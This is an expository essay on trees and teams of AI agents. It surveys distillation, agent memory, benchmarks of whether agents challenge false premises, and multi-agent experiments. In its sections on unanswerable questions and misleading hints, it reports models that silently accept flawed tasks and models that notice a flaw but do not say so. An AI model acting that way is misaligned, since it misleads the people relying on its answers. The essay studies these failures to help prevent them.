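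1. A person answers a question with the help of several copies of X, by writing subquestions, reading the copies' replies and combining them. A program records every decision the person makes.
2. A second model learns to predict those decisions, so that the person doesn't have to take part in answering every question.
3. The second model takes the person's place. It works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
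4. X trains on these questions and answers until it can give similar answers directly.

The improved X then supplies the workers for the first and third steps. In practice, the four processes run continuously during a single training run, though people often describe them as separate rounds of amplification and distillation.

The paper's experiments used simple mathematical problems with known answers, and a short program took the person's place. In one problem, a rule moves each item in a list to a new position, and the task is to find where an item ends up after many applications. To find its position after 64 applications, the program first queries its position after 32, then queries where an item starting from that position ends up after another 32.

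At the start, X can learn the answer for one application by reading the rule, so two calls to X give the answer for two applications. Once X has learned to give that answer in a single call, two calls give the answer for four. After six doublings, a single call gives the answer for 64 applications, which would have taken a chain of 64 steps without training.

If the model starts at ability level A, a round of amplification might raise it to A + a, and distillation might lose d of that. The result is

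A + a − d

so the method makes progress only if the tree gains more than the training loses. The learning curve has a similar structure, with new output on one side and forgetting on the other. But a shipyard forgets when it is idle, while a distilled model loses ability during training, when it fails to learn everything the tree could do.

Distillation can also train a model to follow a manual's procedure without the manual. If the person in the first step follows Alice's instructions, the second model learns to make the same decisions without being given them. But this makes the procedure harder to inspect, because it is spread over millions of numbers in the model instead of written on pages that anyone can read and object to.

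### What happens to a mistake

In the bridge example, distillation can make an error permanent. As long as the tree's messages exist, an inspector can read worker B's full reasoning and find its assumption that one repair would last 30 years. But if developers train a model only on the questions and final answers such as "repair it", the model may learn to recommend repairs too often, and its replies won't include worker B's reasoning for an inspector to check.

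Training, like a vote among copies, mostly removes slips and keeps misconceptions. If the tree always overestimates how long repairs last, the model will learn to do the same, and every worker in the next tree will start with that error.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best-known success of a similar cycle. It searched for better moves than its network would have chosen without searching, and the network then learned from the results. Each game ended in a win or a loss, so errors in evaluating positions would eventually lead to losses. By contrast, a town won't find out for years whether it should have replaced its bridge, and may never find out what the other choice would have cost.

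In Christiano's preferred version of distillation, the model learns to give answers that a person assisted by AI workers would approve of, rather than simply copying the tree's answers. The model can therefore improve on a poor answer if the overseers can recognize a better one, but this doesn't help with a mistake that the overseers share.

The table compares a routine with a distilled model.

| | Routine in a firm | Distilled model |
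|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Actions that fit together, with each person remembering their own part | A tendency to answer as the tree answered |
| Who can read it | Anyone can watch it, but the people involved may be unable to explain it | Nobody can read it directly, though testers can ask it questions |
| How it goes stale | People leave, stop practicing or keep up a habit after conditions change | The facts change while the weights stay the same, or later training overwrites older skills |
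| How errors become fixed | Newcomers copy their colleagues and never learn the original reason | Consistent errors in the training answers reach every copy |
| How people revise it | They persuade and retrain each person involved | Developers collect better answers and train again, which changes every copy at once |

The last row is an advantage for models if the developers know what to fix. A retailer with a bad procedure may have to retrain staff in hundreds of stores, and some managers will ignore the change. But the retailer can also learn from the stores that deviate what would happen under a different procedure. If every worker is the same model, there are no deviations to learn from, so developers have to create the comparison deliberately, for example by giving the same questions to an older version.

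### Playbooks and memory stores for agents

Developers can also save what an agent has learned as text, without changing the model's weights. Some systems give every worker the same playbook, a document of advice that grows as agents complete tasks. Others keep a memory store of separate lessons, and a program chooses which ones to add to each prompt.

Saved text can help a lot when the tasks are alike. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) let models keep notes while they worked through a series of problems. One series was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved about 10% of these without notes. With notes it solved 99%, because it saved a short program that tried all the combinations and then reused it. The know-how fitted on a page, like the notes about radio builders' skills, and the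 problems were all of the same kind.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a playbook for more varied work. One model call attempts a task, another examines the attempt for lessons, and a third adds the lessons to the playbook as short, separate entries. On average, the method did 10.6% better than the comparison methods on agent tasks and 8.6% better on financial ones.

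The separate entries prevent a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. In an earlier method, a model rewrote the whole playbook after each task. In one run, accuracy was 66.7% when the playbook had reached 18,282 tokens. The next rewrite cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no playbook. If the playbook's length is taken as the stock of know-how in the learning curve, the system kept less than 1% of its stock in a single step, a faster loss than even the most pessimistic estimate for shipyards.

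A playbook also needs reliable information about which attempts worked. The method could improve without an answer key when running a program showed whether an attempt had succeeded. When the feedback was poor, the playbook could make the model less accurate, presumably because it filled up with false lessons.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory store of lessons from an agent's failures as well as its successes. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes down a general lesson. Before the next task, a program looks for lessons from similar cases. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the store raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. Adding one lesson to the prompt worked better than adding several, which suggests that choosing the right memory matters as much for agents as it did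 for Joan.

Written memories can also produce something like the card players' rigid habits. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong and colleagues found that when an agent retrieves the record of a similar task, it tends to produce a similar answer. If the record contains a mistake, the agent often repeats it and may then save its own answer as a new record. A correct record can also mislead the agent if the new task only looks like the old one. The researchers got better results by checking records before saving them and deleting those that had proved unhelpful.

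Who writes the advice also matters. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents given no instructions, agents given instructions prepared by people, and agents that wrote their own instructions before starting a task. The instructions prepared by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points, although they made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. The agents' own instructions gave no benefit on average.

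That seems to conflict with the gains from playbooks and memory stores, which models also wrote. The difference is probably that those models wrote after attempting tasks and learning from the results. An agent that writes instructions beforehand can draw only on its pretrained knowledge, which every other copy already has. It might recommend checking the figures in a bridge budget for inflation, but it couldn't warn about this town's odd use of "repair" until a worker had misread the word and someone had pointed out the mistake.

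## Tests of whether workers question badly posed tasks

A playbook can warn workers only about mistakes that someone has already noticed. When a new subtask rests on a false assumption, the worker who receives it may be the only one with evidence that the assumption is false. The rest of the tree benefits only if that worker reports the problem.

### Five replies to a false assumption

Suppose the top worker in the bridge example asks a fourth subquestion: "The state will pay half the cost of a new bridge. How much would the town have to pay?" Worker D receives this question and the budget. The budget lists the price of a new bridge as $6 million and includes a note that the state has turned down the town's grant application. Another worker has reported that repairs would cost $4 million.

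| Reply | What worker D sends back | What happens above |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | "$3 million." | The top worker compares $3 million with $4 million and recommends a new bridge, which will cost the town twice what it expects |
| Ask | "The budget says the state turned down the grant. Should I still assume it will pay half?" | The top worker has to find out and reply before D can finish |
| Refuse | "I can't answer this." | The top worker learns that something is wrong but not what, and may give the same question to another copy |
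| Answer a better question | "$6 million, because the state turned down the grant." | The top worker gets the right figure and the reason in one message |
| Escalate | "This task assumes a grant that the state turned down. Please revise it." | The top worker can correct the assumption here and in any other subtask that relies on it |

Asking and escalating both send the problem upward, but a worker who asks keeps the task, while one who escalates hands it back.

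A guess does the most harm because it looks like any other answer. Once the top worker has compared the two figures, nothing marks the first as doubtful. Agents that keep reusing each other's text can reach what *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls false consensus, in which the share of agents that have adopted a false claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

Answering a better question works well here because D read the note correctly. If the note were about last year's application and the town had since won a grant, D would have replaced a sound question with a bad one. D also has to explain the change, because if the reply is only "$6 million", the top worker may conclude that the bridge costs $12 million in total.

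### Nurses and a telephone order

Employees don't reliably question bad instructions either. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling and colleagues tested nurses at work in a hospital. A caller who claimed to be a doctor told each nurse to give a patient a drug that wasn't on the approved list, at a dose above the safe daily maximum. The drug was a placebo. According to JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, at least 95% of the nurses went ahead, although the order broke the rules. Most nurses in a comparison group, who were only asked what they would do, said they would refuse.

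According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. Encouraging nurses to speak up could therefore have helped only about half of them, because the rest would first have had to notice the problem.

In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated Hofling's 1966 experiment but used Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 obeyed the overdose order, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a page of student revision notes. Simply Psychology explains that nurses who knew what an overdose would do could more easily justify defying the doctor. Because both conditions changed at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the 11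 years between the studies.

A model call in a plain tree has only the first of these advantages. Its general knowledge covers the safe dose of most common drugs but not local facts, such as whether the state turned down this town's grant. It also has no way to check with a colleague whether an order seems odd.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 office workers for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Psych Safety's summary of the paper reports that 34 of them had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. They most often withheld concerns about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. That figure doesn't show how often people keep quiet about problems, since one occasion was enough to count, and all the participants came from part-time MBA classes at one university.

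The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. Model calls have no such relationships. But people also keep quiet when they feel powerless, according to a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison and two colleagues, described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. The third most common reason among Milliken's interviewees was that raising the issue would make no difference, according to NYU Stern. A tree can also make it useless for a model call to object. If the program that runs the tree accepts only a dollar figure from worker D, worker D has no way to object to the question.

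### Questions with a piece missing

The simplest tests of models use questions that have no definite answer and count how often the model points this out. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, defined such questions precisely. Let P be the premises, Q the question and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow logically. A well-posed problem has exactly one:

|F(P, Q)| = 1

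Removing an essential premise leaves a smaller set of premises, P′, for which

|F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

For example, someone who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week covers 540 meters a week. If the problem left out "three times a week", 180 meters and 360 meters would be equally good answers.

Fan and colleagues removed a condition from each of 582 school mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o pointed out the gap in 46.9% of them, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through problems at length before answering), did so in 16.5%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on the altered problems, compared with 1,226 on the intact ones. Reasoning models often identified the gap early but then kept expressing doubt and guessing what the asker had meant. OpenAI's o1 was an exception among reasoning models, pointing out the gap in 55.7% of the problems.

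*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, unclear intent or outdated information. A reply counted as abstention if it avoided a direct answer, for example by admitting ignorance or pointing out the flaw in the question. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training a model to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average.

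*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so, like the nurses who noticed the overdose and went ahead. Developers have since replaced the models that produced these scores with much stronger ones, but newer models can fail in the same two ways, by not noticing a problem or by not reporting it.

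### Software tasks with details left out

An agent with tools can also look for missing information itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving coding agents 500 real software problems, each in three versions: the full description, a summary without important details, and the summary plus a simulated user who had the full description.

In the third version, the prompt required the agents to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then achieved 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions. The best questioners explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder learned from six.

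In another test, the agents chose whether to ask questions, and some of the task descriptions were complete. When told that questions were critical to success, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 18% of the incomplete tasks and asked needlessly about 3% of the complete ones. With a neutral prompt, it failed to ask about 44% of the incomplete tasks. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt. Under the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 94% of the incomplete tasks and 93% of the complete ones, so whether it asked barely depended on whether the task was complete.

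The researchers had summarized the descriptions so heavily that the gaps were fairly obvious. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to notice by removing or obscuring three to five necessary facts in each of 300 database and software tasks, so that an agent would usually discover a gap only after starting work. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the hidden facts. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

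| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, agent may ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

The scores fall so far partly because an agent needs every hidden fact to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the hidden facts in the database tasks. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four facts would ask about all four only 14% of the time. The models therefore notice gaps more often than one would guess from the table, but a decomposition tree can fail in the same way if one bad subtask is enough to make the final answer wrong.

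Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without the tools for exploring the database, and it asked about only 11% of the hidden facts. Workers in a plain tree are often in a similar position, so isolating them can remove the evidence that would have prompted a question.

### Confident bad advice

Worker D's problem is a false statement rather than a missing one. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) created similar problems by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six existing benchmarks, such as one that blames a fault on the wrong settings file. The suggestion was never an order, and the rest of the task stayed the same, so an agent could ignore it and still succeed. Each cell below gives the score without the suggestion and then with it.

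| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 67.9% → 61.7% | 76.5% → 58.0% | 67.4% → 53.9% |
| Software repairs | 90.0% → 75.5% | 80.5% → 64.0% | 79.8% → 71.4% |
| Customer service | 89.2% → 79.2% | 89.1% → 68.8% | 91.4% → 67.2% |

On a harder set of software tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with the bad advice, perhaps because it explored more. A general instruction to watch for misleading suggestions removed only part of the damage.

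In the customer service tasks, a model played the customer, with instructions to give way if the agent objected. Agents did even worse when the customer demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution. So a worker has to notice the mistake and also persuade whoever made the request.

Wu and colleagues attribute this deference partly to training on human ratings, which reward models for agreeing with people. A model call may therefore have learned to defer much as an employee would, even though it has no supervisor to fear.

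*RPCBench* (2026) measures how often models challenge flawed premises in requests for recommendations. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.5, the average detection rate was about 52%, and the false alarm rate on sound requests was only 0.55%. The main difficulty was noticing a flaw, since most models could usually locate it and choose a suitable response once they had detected it. *AM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents rarely asked when a task left its constraints unclear, such as which records they could open.

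### When another model sets the task

These tests mostly present the asker as a person. In a tree, the asker is usually another call to the same model, so the two calls share misconceptions. If the model wrongly learned in training that a repaired girder lasts 30 years, a worker that receives a question based on this mistake will probably accept it. Worker D is more likely to notice the mistake about the grant, because the budget contradicts the question.

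Wu and colleagues had each model write misleading hints for its own test on a set of difficult academic questions, after seeing the correct answers. GPT-5.5's score fell from 45.4% to 38.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 45.5% to 41.6%. A model can therefore mislead a copy of itself even when it could have written a correct hint. The models didn't receive other models' hints on these questions, so the test doesn't show whether their own were especially persuasive.

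In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) had a manager model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan software repairs without seeing the code, and a worker model, GPT-5-mini, carry them out. When the manager's instructions were strict from the start, the worker couldn't adapt to what it found in the code, and it failed if the manager had made wrong assumptions. When the worker had complete freedom, it failed because it drifted away from correct plans.

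Liu therefore gave the worker the original problem and let it use its own judgment on the first attempt. The manager issued strict corrections only after reviewing what had gone wrong. The pair solved 62% of 200 tasks, compared with 51% for the worker alone. The manager also directed the search and reviewed the results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of letting the worker depart from the plan. But it shows how a worker can correct a false assumption without writing an objection, because the manager can see the mistake in the attempted repair.

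Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) assigned the questioning to a separate model in *AgentAsk*. They first examined 824 logs of agents working together and classified the errors in the agents' messages to each other. About 37% were distorted results, and 29% were missing details. In another 27%, the agents used the same word or name for different things, as with the town's "repair". The remaining 7% involved tasks beyond the agent's abilities.

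They then trained a small controller to read each message before it reached the next agent and decide whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say. Accuracy rose by up to 4.69%, and cost and delay rose by less than 10%. The gain is modest for a system that inspects every message, but the controller doesn't depend on workers to notice and report problems.

### What a question costs in a tree

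A person who delegates one task to one agent can often answer the agent's questions in a sentence. In a tree, the parent (the worker that set the subtask) may no longer be running. To get an answer, the program then has to start a new call and supply everything the parent had read.

The parent may not have the answer either. If it copied the claim about the grant from its instructions, it has to pass the question up, perhaps as far as the person who started the tree. If that person misstated the original question, workers further down may have no way to repair it, as Wentworth argued. A question passed up k levels takes 2k messages, since the answer has to come back down. A question from the bottom of the ten-level tree described earlier could therefore take 18 messages.

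Meanwhile, other workers wait. A parent can't combine its answers until the slowest one arrives. If each of ten workers has an independent 10% chance of asking something, the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so most parents would face a delay even though few workers ask.

These costs can make guessing the better choice. Suppose a guess is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs L, a question costs c, and the parent can supply the answer with probability q. Guessing costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, plus (1 − q)(1 − p)L for the occasions when the parent can't help and the worker has to guess anyway. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

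q(1 − p)L > c

If a worker's guess is right 70% of the time, a wrong answer is as bad as wasting 100 calls, and a question uses five calls, the worker should ask a parent who has a 90% chance of knowing the answer. Asking then prevents an expected loss of 27 calls (0.3 × 0.9 × 100), which is more than the five it uses. If the parent has only a 10% chance of knowing, asking prevents an expected loss of just three calls, so the worker should guess.

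*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a related rule for when a weaker model should hand its task to a stronger one. In simulations, the rule failed when the model misjudged its own chance of success. This is a serious limitation, because the agents that Trinh and colleagues tested were often confident in wrong beliefs and saw no need to ask.

### Objections that don't add a round

Worker D can avoid the wait by giving a conditional answer: "$3 million with the grant, $6 million without it. The budget says the state turned it down." The top worker then has a figure for either case and needs to check the grant only if it would change the decision. This works best when few assumptions are in doubt, because three uncertain yes-or-no assumptions produce eight cases.

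When a worker can't give a useful conditional answer, it could send a standard reply that the task is ill-posed. A program could then stop the parent from treating that reply as an ordinary answer. The worker needs to explain what is wrong, since a bare refusal leaves the parent to guess. *EDGE* (2026) repairs agent logs after a failure using a template with one field for the ambiguity and one for the question the agent should have asked. Workers could fill in the same fields before a failure and add the evidence that made them doubt the task.

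Clear rules about when to use the standard reply should help. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether ten models knew when to act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. With explicit rules, their balanced accuracy was at least 97.3%, but they did worse when the delegation was ambiguous. A designer could, for example, require the standard reply whenever an attached document contradicts the task, but a worker can follow that rule only if it notices the contradiction.

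The parent pointers that Collman suggested would let the worker investigate before it objects. D could look up where the claim about the grant came from, and might find that the top worker had only assumed it. However, the worker and any inspector would have more text to read. The instructions for orchestrators in *MS-Eval* (2026) require every subtask to be self-contained, but they also recommend returning to a worker that already has the relevant context. Strong HCH allows the same kind of follow-up.

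The orchestrator can also include in a task any relevant statements already known to be false. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that write computer-checked mathematical proofs and can't see the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestrator can give them a list of false statements, with a counterexample to each, so they don't waste time trying to prove them. This helps only with mistakes that someone has already found.

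Asking a model to check every premise first is less reliable, at least for small models. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B rated the soundness of real questions from internet users, half of which had false premises. It gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84, so it accepted most of both. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checks of this kind make ordinary question answering worse.

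Training can improve a model's judgment about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and it also solved more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on. An agent trained with another method, described in *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

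Both evaluations penalize needless questions. Trinh and colleagues combine precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about) into one score:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to cover four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

Needless questions matter more when most tasks are sound. Suppose a tree has 1,000 subtasks, of which 20 are ill-posed. The table applies two sets of rates to this tree: the average rates from *RPCBench*, and the rates for two of the models that Vijayvargiya and colleagues let decide whether to ask. The two tests used different tasks, so the table is only an illustration.

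| Worker behaves like | Ill-posed subtasks caught, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The average model in *RPCBench* | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strongly encouraged to ask | 16 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strongly encouraged to ask | 19 | 911 |

The second worker may be the best choice even though almost two thirds of its objections are mistaken, because a parent call can settle 29 false alarms with little compute. A person at the top would find them much more tiring. Designers could let parent calls handle objections first and forward to the person only those they can't settle. But a parent may dismiss valid objections to a task's false assumption if it has the same weights as the worker that wrote the task, so the person should also see a random sample of the objections that parents dismissed.

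## Controlled experiments on teams of model agents

When a worker in a tree doesn't challenge a false assumption, the cause may be the model or the way the workers are connected. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the model, tools and task the same while changing who does what and who can talk to whom. No firm can run this experiment cleanly on itself, because its staff would remember the first attempt.

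### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the teams in the main comparison had up to four agents:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
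- In a centralized team, an orchestrator splits the task, hands out the pieces and combines the results. The workers can't talk to each other.
- In a decentralized team, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent in rounds of debate.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other some messages.

The centralized team is closest to a decomposition tree, although it has only one level of workers and its orchestrator can direct them over several rounds. The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with two of the teams.

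| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because they can read different sources at the same time. In one example, one agent studied news and regulation, another read a company's filings, and a third assessed its operations. A single agent had to study these one after another and didn't examine any of them in depth.

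Teams do badly on the Minecraft tasks because each move depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six pieces of diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting job was necessary, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

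The bridge question involves both parallel and sequential work. Two workers can read different documents at the same time, but one needs the other's estimate to compare costs.

Working in a team lowered success by 0.3% on average across all tasks and teams. The effect ranged from −70% to +81%, so the average is little help in predicting the effect on any particular task.

### Were the budgets really equal?

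A team that uses more computing than a single agent has an unfair advantage, so Kim and colleagues aimed to give every setup the same budget, about 4,800 tokens per task on average. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task, and a hybrid team took 44.3. Equal budgets would therefore give the single agent about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110.

However, the paper's token figures don't fit this description. Centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% and 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favored the teams, which makes their failure to outperform single agents on average stronger evidence against them.

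Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on the software and command-line tests. They call it their most robust finding, but their statistics support a weaker claim. After allowing for having only six sets of tasks, they still found clear evidence that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does better, but they no longer considered it confirmed that extra agents help less on those tasks.

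### How errors spread

The paper's most striking numbers are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures created. A simpler measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's:

- for independent teams, 63.0% / 53.4% ≈ 1.18
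- for centralized teams, 53.7% / 53.4% ≈ 1.01

Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents, but independent teams failed about 18% more often. Nothing in an independent team checks one agent's work against another's, so a mistake goes straight into the combined answer.

An orchestrator did reduce one type of error that matters a great deal in trees, forgetting a fact that someone has already established. Single agents made this error at rates between 15.8% and 25.2%, independent teams at 24.1% and centralized teams at 8.3%. In hybrid teams, where workers could also message each other, misunderstandings and conflicts between agents caused 12.4% of errors, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams. The extra messages didn't make hybrid teams more successful. This is some evidence against adding side channels to a tree without a specific reason.

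Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. In its tests on building applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. Total token use rose from the start, however, and neither figure measures quality.

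In centralized teams doing web research, strong workers with a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers with a strong orchestrator, for all three companies' models. This is surprising if splitting the task is the hardest part. An orchestrator can recover from a poor first split when it has only a few workers and several rounds to direct them. It has fewer chances to do so in a tree with many levels.

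### A million moves without a mistake

Small errors become a serious problem in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

and its chance of completing a million is practically zero.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a remedy on the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Models that try to write out the whole solution usually fail with more than five or six disks.

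The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. A program writes a prompt containing the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies are more often wrong.
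4. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this to a model that is right 99.9% of the time.

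| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without an error. A longer task would need only a slightly larger lead, since the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

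Voting works only if the steps are tiny. If one call had to make 10,000 moves in a row, it would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never include two matching correct replies. Voting after every move catches an error before it affects later moves.

The puzzle also suits stateless workers unusually well. For an even number of disks, a well-known strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A worker needs to know only where the disks are and which one moved last, so the notes never grow as they did in Ought's relay.

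### Why the puzzle says little about finding a split

Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt and defined each step beforehand as one move. They describe this as testing "execution" separately from "insight", and say discovering a good decomposition is an open problem.

Wentworth doubted trees mostly because splitting a problem takes insight, and a real project has many different subproblems to split. The Hanoi experiment repeated one long-known split a million times. It shows that errors need not pile up in a long chain of model calls, but it doesn't show that a model could divide an unfamiliar problem.

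It also avoids most of the trouble with identical workers, because a worker given the strategy rarely has to rely on beliefs that every copy shares. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict, at least before the program discarded suspicious replies.

The researchers have begun to test a version in which some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals, and they report promising results on multiplying long numbers. But schools teach a standard way to split multiplication, and anyone can check the result. A vote on how to split the bridge question would be harder to trust, because if no copy thinks of the ambulance station, the winning split will leave it out, however large a lead the program requires.

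### Three experiments on hierarchy

Researchers have also tested whether teams of agents need bosses, with results that seem to disagree.

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organizes agents like a company. Three executive agents plan the work and decide how many agents it needs, a drafter and a reviewer produce an answer (sometimes with a specialist's help), and two more agents prepare the final version and check its format. In the flat version, nearly all of these agents discuss the problem as equals. The company structure scored higher than the flat one in seven of nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens.

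Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reports the opposite from more than 25,000 runs. In the hierarchical version, a coordinator assigns every agent a role, and the agents work in parallel. In the version that did best, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads everything the earlier agents have produced, chooses its own role and may decide to contribute nothing. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the turn-taking teams scored 0.875 out of 1, and the hierarchical teams scored 0.767.

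*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) changed much less. It compared teams whose manager could send work back up to twice with teams whose manager could only comment. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and wrote business reports about 43 laptops from product details and customer reviews. The teams whose manager could send work back used about 50% more tokens, but their reports scored slightly lower for usefulness, at 4.62 out of 5 rather than 4.72.

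| | Wang and colleagues | Dochkina | Agachan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions about supplied texts | Open-ended plans, such as a move to a new security system | Business reports |
| Models | GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 in the main comparison | Five models, assigned to roles at random |
| Who decided the score | A comparison with reference answers | One model as judge | Five models as judges, plus a program that checked technical details |
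| What the boss could do | Choose who worked and how | Assign roles before the work began | Order revisions |
| Better structure | Usually the hierarchy | Turn-taking | No power to order revisions |

These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because "hierarchy" means something different in each study. Dochkina's best teams still had some outside structure, since someone else had fixed the order of turns. In a pilot with a weaker model, teams in which every agent decided for itself at the same time scored lowest, at 0.503, compared with 0.640 for teams with a coordinator and 0.724 for teams that took turns. Agents that couldn't see what the others were doing often chose the same role.

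Turn-taking also gave agents more information. The tenth agent in a sequence has read nine finished contributions, while a coordinator's workers haven't read any. The higher scores may therefore come from seeing earlier work and not from working without a coordinator. Turn-taking resembles Ought's chain of workers more than a tree. As in a chain, the agents can't work at the same time, and each has more to read than the last.

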